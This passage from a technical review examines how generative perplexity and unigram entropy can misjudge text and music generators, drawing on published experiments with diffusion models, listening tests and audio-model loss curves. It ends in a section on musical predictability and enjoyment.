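| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
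| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95 percent | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Text generated by beam search has the lowest perplexity by a small margin, and one sample keeps repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, so the model tends to stay in a loop once it starts. Human text is much less probable than beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that people avoid stating the obvious, which would keep their words from being as predictable as possible.

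They conclude that a good generator's perplexity should be close to that of human text, not as low as possible. Nucleus sampling came closest in their experiments. It also scored highest, at 0.97, on a measure that combines human judgments with the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling at temperature 0.7 scored 0.08 on that measure, despite its much lower perplexity.

Sampling from all tokens, by contrast, gave text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together come up often enough to derail a passage. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability.

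Users can change generative perplexity by adjusting these settings. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a sampling method that holds the perplexity of the generated text at a target the user picks. Because the score is adjustable, a low one doesn't by itself show that the model is good.

### Temperature and numerical precision in diffusion models

For diffusion models, the effect of these settings can be larger than the differences between models. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) changes only how MDLM, a public text diffusion model from 2024, draws tokens from its probabilities, and scores the samples with the smaller GPT-2.

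| Steps | Temperature 1, 64-bit | Temperature 1, 32-bit | Temperature 0.9, 64-bit | Temperature 0.9, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 | 338.7 | 109.8 | 102.2 |
| 64 | 154.9 | 107.6 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| 256 | 115.5 | 61.5 | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 21.8 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduced the samples' perplexity more than using 16 times as many steps. At 1,024 steps, the two changes together reduced it by a factor of almost five without changing the model's weights.

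The precision effect comes from how the program draws tokens. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the token with the highest total. An unlikely token is chosen only if its noise is extremely large, and 32-bit random numbers are too coarse to produce such values often enough. Rare tokens therefore come up too seldom, as if the temperature were lower. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) identified this fault, and many later programs switched to 64-bit numbers. The table shows that the effect is small at 16 steps but large at 1,024, so older comparisons could be misleading. Anyone publishing a score should also report the precision, temperature and number of steps.

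Lowering the temperature can also have a legitimate purpose. When a diffusion model fills in two blanks at once, it draws each token independently of the other, so it can produce "New" followed by "Angeles". This makes the output more random than the model's predictions justify, and a lower temperature partly corrects for it. Amin and colleagues prove that for such parallel sampling, temperature 1 is almost never the best choice, even if every prediction is exact. A next-token model with exact predictions doesn't have this problem, because it draws each token based on the ones already drawn.

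### Good scores without a trained model

The usual safeguard against repetition is to report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity. Unigram entropy is the entropy of the token frequencies within one sample, averaged over samples. It is low when a text keeps using the same few words, and both *RangeSWA* and Amin and colleagues flag results below 5 nats. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* reports it in bits, where that threshold would be about 7.2.

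Franca and Tong tested the pair of measures with four generators that have no trained parameters. They use only counts of tokens and phrases from a training corpus:

- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
- Mirror draws half a text in this way and then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end, so every sample is identical.
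- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from a list of the most common ones.

The table compares them with human text and some trained generators on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The last column gives MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, where 1 is the best score.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy, nats | MAUVE |
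|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M, diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid, diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Next-token model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-k IID, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM, diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

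Periodic opens with ", the. to of and a in" and continues like that. It beats every trained generator in the study except CoBit-M on perplexity, and all of them on unigram entropy. Its perplexity is probably so low because the list repeats after 400 tokens, after which GPT-2 Large can predict the text by copying. Other list lengths gave perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below human text, with unigram entropies in the same range as those of the trained models.

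Nobody would mistake these word lists for good writing, but the two measures also fail on passages that people wrote. Jiang and colleagues took real texts from OpenWebText and damaged them in controlled ways, with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens in each collection:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One real passage, copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
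| Different passages, each repeated within its text | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| 205 repetitive texts and 307 texts of joined passages | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The last collection nearly matches real text on unigram entropy because its repetitive texts have too little variety of words, its joined texts have too much, and the two effects cancel out.

Testing more samples would not help. If all texts have the same length, each can be plotted as a point, with its log perplexity on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. A collection's scores are the average of its points, and a weighted average of at most three of those points always gives the same result. A generator that produces only those texts, in proportion to their weights, therefore gets the same two scores as the collection.

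### Do people prefer samples with a lower score?

Franca and Tong also ran a small human study. Nine raters compared the first 35 words of samples from twelve trained generators and from real web pages, each time choosing the more fluent and coherent text. Franca and Tong converted the 300 usable comparisons into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner takes points from the loser. They left out samples from the four untrained generators because those are obviously incoherent.

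Human raters scored two diffusion models, ELF-M and Plaid, slightly above real text, and these models also had the second- and third-lowest perplexities among the trained generators. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity but ranked ninth of twelve in the human ratings. From the published numbers, I calculate a rank correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and high human ratings, or 0.89 without CoBit-M.

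For ordinary trained models, generative perplexity seems to be a fair guide to whether a short passage reads well. The evidence is thin, with fewer than 50 comparisons per generator and no test of longer passages. The raters also couldn't notice when a generator's samples resembled each other, as CoBit-M's do. On a scale of overlap between samples where identical texts score 1, CoBit-M scores 0.545 and human text scores 0.05. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its perplexity but moved its output further from real text.

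#### A 4.6-fold lead with no gain in quality

Amin and colleagues measured both quality and diversity. They gave a language model, gpt-oss-120b, groups of eight samples from the same generator, without naming the generator. The model rated the quality of each sample and sorted the eight by content. From these results they calculated quality and diversity scores, each from 0 to 10. Eight different usable texts get 10 for diversity, and four copies each of two texts get 3.33.

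They used this to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model trained to produce good text in few steps. The table gives the results at the standard sampling settings:

| Steps | DiDi-Instruct's perplexity advantage | MDLM's lead in quality | MDLM's lead in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.58 times lower | 0.00 | 2.61 |
| 64 | 3.78 times lower | 0.20 | 2.76 |
| 256 | 3.49 times lower | 1.50 | 2.11 |
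| 1,024 | 3.31 times lower | 0.77 | 2.61 |

At 16 steps, perplexity was 4.6 times lower, but judged quality was no better and variety was clearly lower. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats whole chunks of sensible sentences. The second copy of a chunk is easy to predict, which lowers perplexity, while the varied words inside it keep unigram entropy high. This fits the experiment with repeated real passages, but Amin and colleagues observed it by reading samples and did not test whether removing the repetition would close the gap.

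The comparison rests on a language model's quality scores for 40 samples per model and setting. The same method did confirm an improvement when Amin and colleagues lowered MDLM's temperature and precision. All five judge models they tried gave MDLM higher quality scores at every number of steps in the table of settings above, but the gain was modest. At 1,024 steps, the main judge's quality score rose from 5.15 to 5.47, while perplexity fell from 107.1 to 21.8.

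### Partial repairs

#### Curves instead of single scores

Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each generator at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against unigram entropy. They found that small changes in temperature could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models, even though all the settings gave reasonable entropies. Plotting the curves lets one compare generators at the same entropy. If two generators have equal entropy, then by the identity above, the one with lower perplexity has the smaller divergence from the scorer.

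Even then, there may be no single best model. Of the three models, Duo had the lowest perplexity when their samples had the same entropy as human text, but CANDI had the highest entropy when their samples had the same perplexity as human text.

The larger problem is that the identity requires the generator's entropy over whole samples, and unigram entropy is only a stand-in. Pynadath and colleagues explicitly assume that the two rank generators in the same order. Periodic violates this assumption. It has only one output, so its true entropy is zero, but its unigram entropy is higher than that of any trained model. Its perplexity is also lower than Plaid's, so the rule for reading the curves would place Periodic closer to the scorer than Plaid.

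The stand-in is also doubtful for trained models. Lowering MDLM's temperature to 0.9 at 1,024 steps, with 64-bit numbers, reduced its log perplexity by 1.07 nats per token but its unigram entropy by only 0.37. The other 0.70 could come from a better match to the scorer, a loss of variety that unigram entropy misses, or both. I still prefer a curve to a single score, because a curve at least prevents someone from winning a comparison by choosing a convenient temperature.

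#### Entropy at each position

Franca and Tong consider measuring entropy across samples, based on how much the first token varies over all samples, then the second, and so on. This entropy is zero for Periodic. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes the advantage of producing the same text every time.

But the correction treats positions as unrelated, so it misses copying within a text. The second half of a Mirror text varies as much at each position as the first half, although it adds nothing new. After the correction, Mirror scores better than every trained diffusion model in the study.

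#### More than one scorer

Using several scoring models guards against the quirks of any one model. It doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a score computed on one sample at a time can't show whether the samples repeat one another, however good the scoring model is. Amin and colleagues rescored the MDLM and DiDi-Instruct samples with both GPT-2 Large and the newer and larger Qwen3-8B. The two models' scores agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and both models gave DiDi-Instruct the better score in all eight comparisons.

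#### A profile of measures

Franca and Tong propose replacing the single number with several measures. To judge the quality of individual samples, they recommend pairwise comparisons by a capable language model, reported with unigram entropy and the entropy at each position. Three of the four judge models they tried ranked every untrained generator below every trained one. The fourth picked no winner in 93 percent of comparisons. Their preferred judge, Nemotron, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, about the same as generative perplexity. Its advantage is therefore that it doesn't mistake word lists for good text, not that it ranks ordinary models better.

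For the output as a whole, they recommend several measures that compare a collection of samples with a collection of real texts. One of them fits a simple compression program to each collection and counts the extra bits each program needs to encode the other collection. The program fitted to human text needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's samples, so the samples look realistic. But the program fitted to ELF-M's samples needed 0.181 extra bits per byte for human text, so the samples cover too little of what people write.

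These comparisons have limits too. The compression program uses at most two and a half bytes of preceding context, so it can't measure whether a text makes sense. MAUVE gives higher values with fewer samples, and one model fell from fourth to eighth place when the number of samples rose from 128 to 1,024. Jiang and colleagues propose another such measure and warn that these measures can hide rare failures. If 1 percent of a generator's output is garbage and the rest is perfect, the discrepancy under their measure is one ten-thousandth of that for garbage alone.

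All of this evidence comes from text. Scoring music the same way requires either a scorer that uses the same tokens as the generator or re-encoding the audio with the scorer's codec, which loses whatever that codec discards. Repetition is also harder to treat as a fault in music, because songs repeat their choruses on purpose. A scorer with enough context will assign low surprisal both to the second chorus of a good song and to the output of a generator stuck in a loop. Even corrupted music can have a low loss.

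## Checking perplexity against listeners' ratings of music

Researchers have compared perplexity with listeners' ratings in two ways. Some train a few models and check whether the one with the lowest held-out loss makes the music people like best. Others use a single model to score many clips and check whether clips with a low loss get high ratings. Perplexity has ranked models fairly well in a handful of small studies, but average loss has been almost useless for ranking clips.

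### Note-based models with both losses and listening tests

In *Music Transformer*, Huang, Vaswani and colleagues (2018) ran a listening test on three models trained on about 1,100 performances from a piano competition. One was an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. The others were a standard transformer and a transformer with relative attention, which directly gives the network the distance between two tokens.

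Listeners heard two continuations of the same opening and said which was more musical. The continuations came from the three models and from real performances, which gave six pairings of sources. With ten openings, that made 60 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

| Source | Validation loss | Perplexity | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real performances | | | 61 | 6 | 23 |
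| Transformer with relative attention | 1.835 | 6.3 | 52 | 6 | 32 |
| LSTM | 1.969 | 7.2 | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| Standard transformer | 1.861 | 6.4 | 17 | 4 | 69 |

The model with the lowest loss also won the most comparisons, but listeners ranked the other two in the opposite order from their losses. The LSTM had the highest loss, 0.108 above the standard transformer's, which is four times the gap between the two transformers. Yet it beat the standard transformer in 22 of their 30 direct comparisons and lost 5. That win missed the paper's strict significance threshold (1 percent divided by six tests), though it would pass a 5 percent threshold divided the same way. The continuations lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, so long-range structure can't have mattered much to the ratings.

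Yu, Lu and colleagues tested longer pieces in *Museformer* (2022). They trained five transformers on songs from the Lakh MIDI collection, which average about 15,000 tokens each in the encoding they used. Ten people then rated pieces the models generated from 1 to 10.

| Model | Perplexity, first 1,024 tokens | Perplexity, first 10,240 tokens | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museformer | 1.64 | 1.35 | 7.12 |
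| Transformer-XL | 1.64 | 1.43 | 6.44 |
| Longformer | 1.65 | 1.45 | 6.44 |
| Linear Transformer | 1.86 | 1.64 | 6.30 |
| Music Transformer | 1.66 | 2.55 | 5.90 |

Over 10,240 tokens, perplexity ranks the models in the same order as the listeners did, apart from a tie in the ratings. Over 1,024 tokens, or six to seven bars, the perplexities of four of the five models are within 0.02 of each other, even though their ratings range from 5.90 to 7.12. The Music Transformer was trained on short chunks because it used so much memory, and its predictions got much worse later in the song, which a perplexity test on short excerpts would have missed.

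The ratings are noisy, with standard deviations of nearly two points. Museformer beat each of the four other models in direct comparisons at the 5 percent level, but only its win over the Music Transformer remains significant after correcting for the four comparisons. To compare structure, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly bars at various distances resemble one another in real and generated songs. Transformer-XL's error on this measure was three times Longformer's, although their perplexities were almost equal. Listeners gave the two models similar scores for long-term structure, so they may not have noticed the difference.

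#### When training includes other versions of the test pieces

A model's loss can also fall because its training data contains another performance or arrangement of a test piece. In *Beyond File-Level Splits*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a closely similar version of each of 100 test pieces. They then replaced 3.29 percent of the training windows with either those versions or unrelated music. Training on the similar versions lowered the loss by 20 to 30 percent for four transformers, but by only 5 percent for an LSTM.

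Overlap between the training and test sets may help explain the LSTM's surprising result in the 2018 listening test. Pianists at a competition often play the same works. For MAESTRO, a later collection from the same competition, Bai and colleagues found that with a random split, about 68 percent of test files have another version of the same work in the training set. If the 2018 split had the same overlap, it probably lowered the transformers' losses more than the LSTM's, and the LSTM was a better model than its loss suggested.

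In a separate blind test, 80 listeners gave 4,800 ratings to eight-second continuations. Some came from models trained on all the data, and others from models trained without the versions of the test pieces that the paper's method had detected. The models trained on all the data reproduced long passages of the test music at match rates of 22 to 24 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the others. The average musicality ratings differed by no more than 0.09 on a five-point scale, and all four confidence intervals included zero. The widest intervals allow a difference of about a quarter of a point, so there may be a small effect. But lowering the loss by training on versions of the test pieces doesn't seem to make the music noticeably better.

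#### The same model with two ways of generating

*Counterpoint by Convolution* (Huang, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2019) used Coconet, a network that fills in missing notes of Bach chorales in any order. Coconet generated some chorales by writing each note once, in random order, and others by repeatedly erasing part of the score and filling it in again, so it could correct earlier mistakes. In a test with 96 ratings, listeners found the rewritten chorales more like Bach than those written once, and there was no significant difference between the rewritten chorales and real Bach.

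Both methods used the same network, so its held-out loss can't explain the difference. The network's loss on its own samples did agree with the listeners, at 1.09 per time step for the single pass and 0.52 for the rewritten chorales. This is a form of generative perplexity in which the generator scores its own output, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. A chorale that held one chord throughout might well have scored even better.

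The paper also warns that a finer time grid lowers the loss per step, because most steps then only continue a held note. Coconet's loss when predicting in chronological order was 7.79 per step on a quarter-note grid and 2.22 on a sixteenth-note grid. Four sixteenths make a quarter, so the loss per quarter note was 8.88 on the finer grid, higher than on the coarser one.

*The NES Music Database* (2018), a collection of video game music, divides time into 24 steps per second, and each voice repeats its previous note about 83 percent of the time. Suppose a model predicts every held note with certainty and has a perplexity of 20 on the other 17 percent of steps. Its overall perplexity is 20^0.17, or about 1.7, which reveals little about how well it predicts the melody. The database's baseline results therefore include a separate score for "points of interest", which depends very little on the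 number of steps per second.

Several developers of music models have been cautious about likelihood for such reasons. Oore and colleagues warned in 2018 that it can be "quite misleading" for generated performances, and they also collected comments from professional musicians. *Generating Music with a Self-Correcting Non-Chronological Autoregressive Model* (2020) presents a model that can delete notes as well as add them. The paper rejects log-likelihood for comparing this model with models like Coconet, and also uses a listener survey.

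### MusicGen at three sizes

For recorded sound, the clearest comparison comes from *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), which introduced MusicGen. It reports perplexity for three model sizes on the developers' own test set, along with people's ratings of the samples' overall quality from 1 to 100. It also reports ratings on MusicCaps, a public set of music descriptions.

| Parameters | Perplexity | Quality, own test set | Quality, MusicCaps |
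|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| 3.3 billion | 46.1 | 79.2 | 84.8 |

On the developers' test set, the largest model had the best perplexity but a lower rating than the middle one. On MusicCaps, rated quality rose with model size. The margins of error are 1 to 1.5 points, so the largest model's rank does seem to differ between the two sets of ratings. Either the best size depends on the prompts, or the ratings vary more between test sessions than the margins suggest. Three models are too few to show how closely perplexity tracks quality, and all three come from the same family, where the link should be strongest.

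### Adding noise can lower the loss

The entropy of the data cancels out when several models score the same test set, but not when one model scores different clips. A slow drone will usually have a lower loss than a busy jazz solo because there is less to predict, even if the solo is much better music.

In *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) took 15-second clips of music and, starting five seconds in, replaced between 0.1 and 4 seconds with white noise at a similar loudness. They used 20 songs from MusicGen's training data, 140 clips generated by the smallest MusicGen, and 78 classical pieces from another collection. Four versions of MusicGen scored every clip with and without the noise.

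Very short bursts of noise hardly changed the average loss, while longer ones lowered it. Across about 78 combinations of model, dataset and noise length, the correlation between noise length and the change in loss was stronger than −0.85. Each data point is an average over many clips, so the correlation shows that the trend is consistent but doesn't measure how often noise lowers the loss of a single clip.

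YuE, a song generator with 1 billion parameters, showed the same trend on the songs from MusicGen's training data and on the classical pieces. On clips that YuE had generated, the length of the noise made no significant difference, but every clip had a lower loss with noise than without it.

#### Why the loss falls

The loss jumps when the noise begins, because noise is an unlikely continuation of the music. After about a tenth of a second, the loss drops and stays low until the noise ends. When the music returns, it fluctuates around its usual level.

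For example, suppose music has a loss of 5 nats per frame, while noise has a loss of 8 for its first five frames and 4 after that. At 50 frames per second, a 0.1-second burst of noise adds 15 nats in total. A four-second burst adds the same 15 nats at the start, but then lowers the loss by 1 nat on each of the other 195 frames. Over a 15-second clip, this lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats per frame and the perplexity by 21 percent. With these made-up numbers, any burst longer than 0.4 seconds gives the ruined clip a lower perplexity than the original.

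White noise is easy for MusicGen to predict even though each sample of its waveform is random. MusicGen predicts codec tokens, not the waveform, and a lossy codec doesn't have to preserve the random details. Noise also sounds the same from one moment to the next, whereas music keeps introducing new notes. Li and colleagues attribute the low loss to this regularity.

They call the pattern the "Context Amnesia Effect" because the predictions during the noise no longer seem to depend on the music before it. That may be partly true, but a perfect predictor would also adapt to the noise. After a second of steady noise, it makes sense to predict more noise, so the loss should be low. The unstable predictions after the noise ends are better evidence of a fault in the model, since the earlier music is still in its context and should help it predict what comes next.

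#### Shuffled music

A second experiment cut music into segments of 1 to 200 frames and shuffled them. Shuffling very short segments raised the loss sharply. With long segments, the overall loss stayed close to the original's, although the musical form was badly damaged.

The reason is similar. A 200-frame segment lasts four seconds, and the music within it is intact. Only the first few frames after each cut are hard to predict, and the rest are easy to predict from what has just been played. This is the averaging problem that Fang and colleagues found with long texts.

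#### What this means for ordinary output

Music generators rarely produce four seconds of white noise in the middle of a song, so these experiments can't show how often average loss misranks ordinary clips. They also had no listeners, though the noise obviously made the clips worse. The results do show that a low loss doesn't establish that a clip is good, and that keeping the clips with the lowest loss can favour damaged ones.

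The shuffling experiment is closer to a real problem, since a generator can produce pleasant four-second stretches that don't add up to a song, and average loss probably won't reveal this. Steady hiss, a stuck chord or a long silence might also lower the loss, as white noise did, though the paper did not test them.

### Average loss and ratings on five datasets

Later in 2026, the same three researchers, Li, Liu and Wang, tested ordinary generated music in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* They used MusicGen to score about 17,600 clips from five datasets that include human ratings or preferences. One of these, AIME, comes from Grötschla, Solak and colleagues' *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), in which 2,500 people compared songs from 12 generators.

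The correlation between listeners' ratings and a simple predictor that used only a clip's mean loss was between −0.30 and 0.24 on each of the five datasets, and −0.08 on all five combined.

These correlations compare actual ratings with the ratings that Li and colleagues' fitted predictor gave from mean loss, so their signs don't show whether listeners prefer high or low loss. The correlation would be positive if people gave low-loss clips higher ratings in both the training and the test clips, but also if they preferred high-loss clips in both. A negative correlation means that the relationship the predictor learned from the training clips was reversed in the test clips.

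The sizes of the correlations are still informative, because if the predictor is a straight line, its predictions correlate with the ratings as strongly as the mean loss itself does. In that case, even the strongest result, −0.30, accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in ratings. The paper does not explain why this result is negative, which is strange because the training and test clips came from the same generators and a fitted line should rarely get the direction so wrong.

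### The shape of the curves predicts much more

A mean loses the order of events, so Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict ratings from the whole loss curve, which gives the surprisal at each moment for each of MusicGen's four codebooks. Other networks used the entropy curve, which shows how uncertain MusicGen's prediction was before each token.

A third type of input consisted of features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from MusicGen's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 4,096. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a flute or a drum pattern. The autoencoder came from earlier work and was trained without ratings.

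For comparison, the paper includes Audiobox Aesthetics, a Meta model that gives an audio clip separate scores for enjoyment, usefulness, production complexity and production quality. The table shows each predictor's correlation with human ratings, using the smallest MusicGen. For Audiobox, it shows only the score that did best.

| Dataset | Mean loss | Audiobox | Loss curve | Entropy curve | Internal features | All three inputs |
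|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicEval | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SongEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AIME | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MusicPref | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Music Arena | −0.08 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| All five | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The loss curve does far better than its average on every dataset. The internal features do even better on every dataset except MusicPref, and adding the loss curves to them usually makes little difference.

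Li and colleagues measured how strongly the curves rise and fall at different speeds in 270 test clips from MusicEval. Clips whose curves varied mostly over one to five seconds tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of about −0.39. Variation in entropy at the speed of the beat went with higher ratings (0.41), as did variation in loss at slightly faster speeds (0.48). Li and colleagues suggest that a clear pulse helps, while music that seems to start again every few seconds sounds unstable. These correlations are larger than any found for the mean, but they come from one dataset and the paper examined many speeds.

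#### Confident or uncertain, right or wrong

The same 270 clips show why loss and entropy are more useful together. Within each clip, Li and colleagues labelled the tokens in the top and bottom quarters for loss and for entropy, which gives four combinations of high and low values. "Wrong" here means only that the model gave the actual token a low probability.

| Type of token | Entropy | Loss | Correlation of its share with ratings |
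|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | Low | Low | 0.03 |
| Uncertain but right | High | Low | −0.12 |
| Confident but wrong | Low | High | −0.18 |
| Uncertain and wrong | High | High | 0.29 |

Wrong predictions have a high loss whether the model was confident or uncertain, but the two kinds go with opposite ratings. When the model is confident and wrong, the music has broken a pattern that seemed settled, which the paper suggests is often an audible fault. The start of a noise burst is probably an example. Wrong predictions made with uncertainty occur where many continuations were plausible and the music took one of the less expected ones, which can sound perfectly good. The average loss combines both kinds, so their opposite relationships with ratings partly cancel.

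As a check, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can process audio, assess short excerpts around such tokens. It rated 6 of 10 confident-but-wrong excerpts as disruptive, compared with 3 of 10 uncertain-and-wrong ones. With so few excerpts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The strongest of these simple measures was excess surprise, which is the loss minus the entropy, averaged over the clip. The earlier model gives four notes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.75 bits. If one of the least likely notes comes next, the surprisal is 3 bits and the excess is 1.25, while the most likely note gives an excess of −0.75. When the model draws notes from its own probabilities, the excess averages zero.

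Excess surprise partly avoids the problem with drones and jazz solos, because a busy passage raises both the loss and the entropy. A positive average means that the music was less predictable than the model's entropy implied. Excess surprise had a correlation of 0.30 with ratings, which would fit the idea that listeners enjoy some surprise. A simpler possibility is that excess surprise partly indicates which generator made the clip. MusicEval contains clips from several generators, and the smallest MusicGen, an old and fairly weak model, may predict music from better generators poorly.

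The correlation is also far too weak to choose the better of two clips reliably. It accounts for 9 percent of the variation in ratings, and with 270 clips its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.40.

#### What the internal features pick up

Li and colleagues ranked the internal features by how closely each one's contribution to the predicted rating tracked the actual ratings. A professional music producer who had not seen the ranking then described the sounds that most activated some of these features. For top-ranked features, the sounds included classical strings, folk guitar and a choir with plucked instruments. For bottom-ranked features, they included random high-frequency noise, dissonant violins and bad vocals with noisy percussion.

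The bottom of the list is encouraging because it contains faults that most listeners would dislike, but the top looks more like a list of genres. Perhaps the raters liked classical and folk music, or the better generators happened to make more of it. In either case, the predictor might fail on a dataset of dance music. The ranking was also imperfect, since two features with almost no link to ratings got descriptions such as "harsh sound, bad groove".

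### How much of the improvement is real?

The comparison with Audiobox favors the new predictors, which were trained on rated clips from each dataset, while Audiobox scored clips without that training. Li and colleagues only rescaled its scores to the range of the ratings, which hardly affects a correlation. A fairer test would train the same small network on features from an audio model, using the same clips. Without that test, the results don't show that MusicGen's internal signals contain more information about quality than the sound itself does.

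According to the paper, every predictor based on these signals beat Audiobox on the same clips. But the published Audiobox correlations are for the full datasets, where the loss curve alone has a lower correlation than the best Audiobox score on both MusicEval and SongEval.

#### Recognising the generator

Another problem concerns the ratings themselves. In MusicPref and Music Arena, each clip took part in only one comparison, which is too little to give it a reliable rating of its own. Li and colleagues therefore calculated an Elo rating for each generator from all its comparisons. Each clip received its generator's rating plus a small adjustment for its own result:

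clip rating = generator's rating + 16 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose generator A is rated 100 points above generator B, so A should win 64 percent of the time. A clip from A gains about 6 points for a win and drops about 10 for a loss. Winning instead of losing therefore changes a clip's rating by 16 points, much less than the 100 points between the generators.

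A predictor could do very well on such ratings just by recognising the generator. If A and B each supply half the clips, a predictor that gave every clip its generator's rating would have a correlation of 0.99, even though it could not tell a good clip from a bad one by the same generator. A predictor could learn to recognise the generators because clips from each appear in both the training and the test data, and generators may leave recognisable traces in the sound.

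This would explain the results on MusicPref, where the loss curve alone reached a correlation of 0.95 and some predictors based on the larger MusicGen reached 0.99. A predictor given only one of the two clips could not predict the winner that reliably, so correlations this high are possible only if differences between generators make up nearly all the variation in the ratings.

Music Arena may offer a further shortcut. The researchers kept only the part of each clip that people had listened to, up to three minutes, and averaged longer curves down to a fixed length, so longer listening produces smoother curves. People may also listen longer to music they like.

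MusicEval and SongEval provide better evidence than AIME because experts rated each clip directly, whereas AIME has 12 comparisons per clip. The predictors with all three inputs reached correlations of 0.79 to 0.84 on these two datasets, well above Audiobox. Some of that correlation could still come from the predictors recognising which generator made a clip, since better generators tend to get higher ratings there too. Training on some generators and testing on others would check for this. So would calculating the correlation separately for each generator's clips, which is what matters to someone choosing the best of ten tracks from the same model.

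## How predictability relates to enjoyment and judged creativity

Average loss could be almost useless for ranking clips even if listeners care a lot about predictability. If people most enjoy moderately surprising music, ratings would rise with surprise up to some level and then fall, so a straight line fitted to ratings against loss could be nearly flat. Keeping only a generator's most predictable samples would then favour the boring ones. Psychologists have tested for decades whether enjoyment of music peaks at moderate surprise, with mixed results.

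### The inverted U and theories of expectation

Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, linked pleasure to intermediate levels of arousal in 1874. In the 1960s and 1970s, Daniel Berlyne applied this idea to art, proposing that liking rises with complexity, novelty or uncertainty up to a peak and then falls, in an upside-down U.

Berlyne's hypothesis concerns the overall level of stimulation, whereas Leonard Meyer's *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956) deals with single moments. Listeners learn from a style what usually comes next, and Meyer argued that music moves them by delaying or frustrating those expectations before satisfying them. A chord that delays the expected final chord may be as improbable as a random wrong chord, but only the delaying chord leaves the listener waiting for the final one.

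In *Sweet Anticipation* (2006), David Huron separates several sources of expectation, which are summarised in *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025). Schematic expectations come from knowing a style, veridical ones from knowing the particular piece, and dynamic ones from patterns in the piece so far. On Huron's account, both predictable and surprising music can please, because a correct prediction feels good in itself and a surprise can become pleasant once the listener realises it is harmless.

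The evidence for the inverted U is mixed. A 2017 review by Chmiel and Schubert covered 57 studies of music and found strong support for the full curve in 15. In another 35, liking only rose or only fell, which is weak support because any steady trend fits one half of the curve. The studies also measured complexity in many different ways, some of them arbitrary.

### Melodies

Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, tried to fix this by measuring surprise with a probability model. They played 55 unaccompanied melodies from real pieces, each about 30 seconds long, to 43 people. They used the same synthesised flute sound for every melody so that differences in instrument could not affect the ratings. Listeners rated each melody from 1 to 7, and the researchers excluded the 18 percent of trials in which the listener recognised the music.

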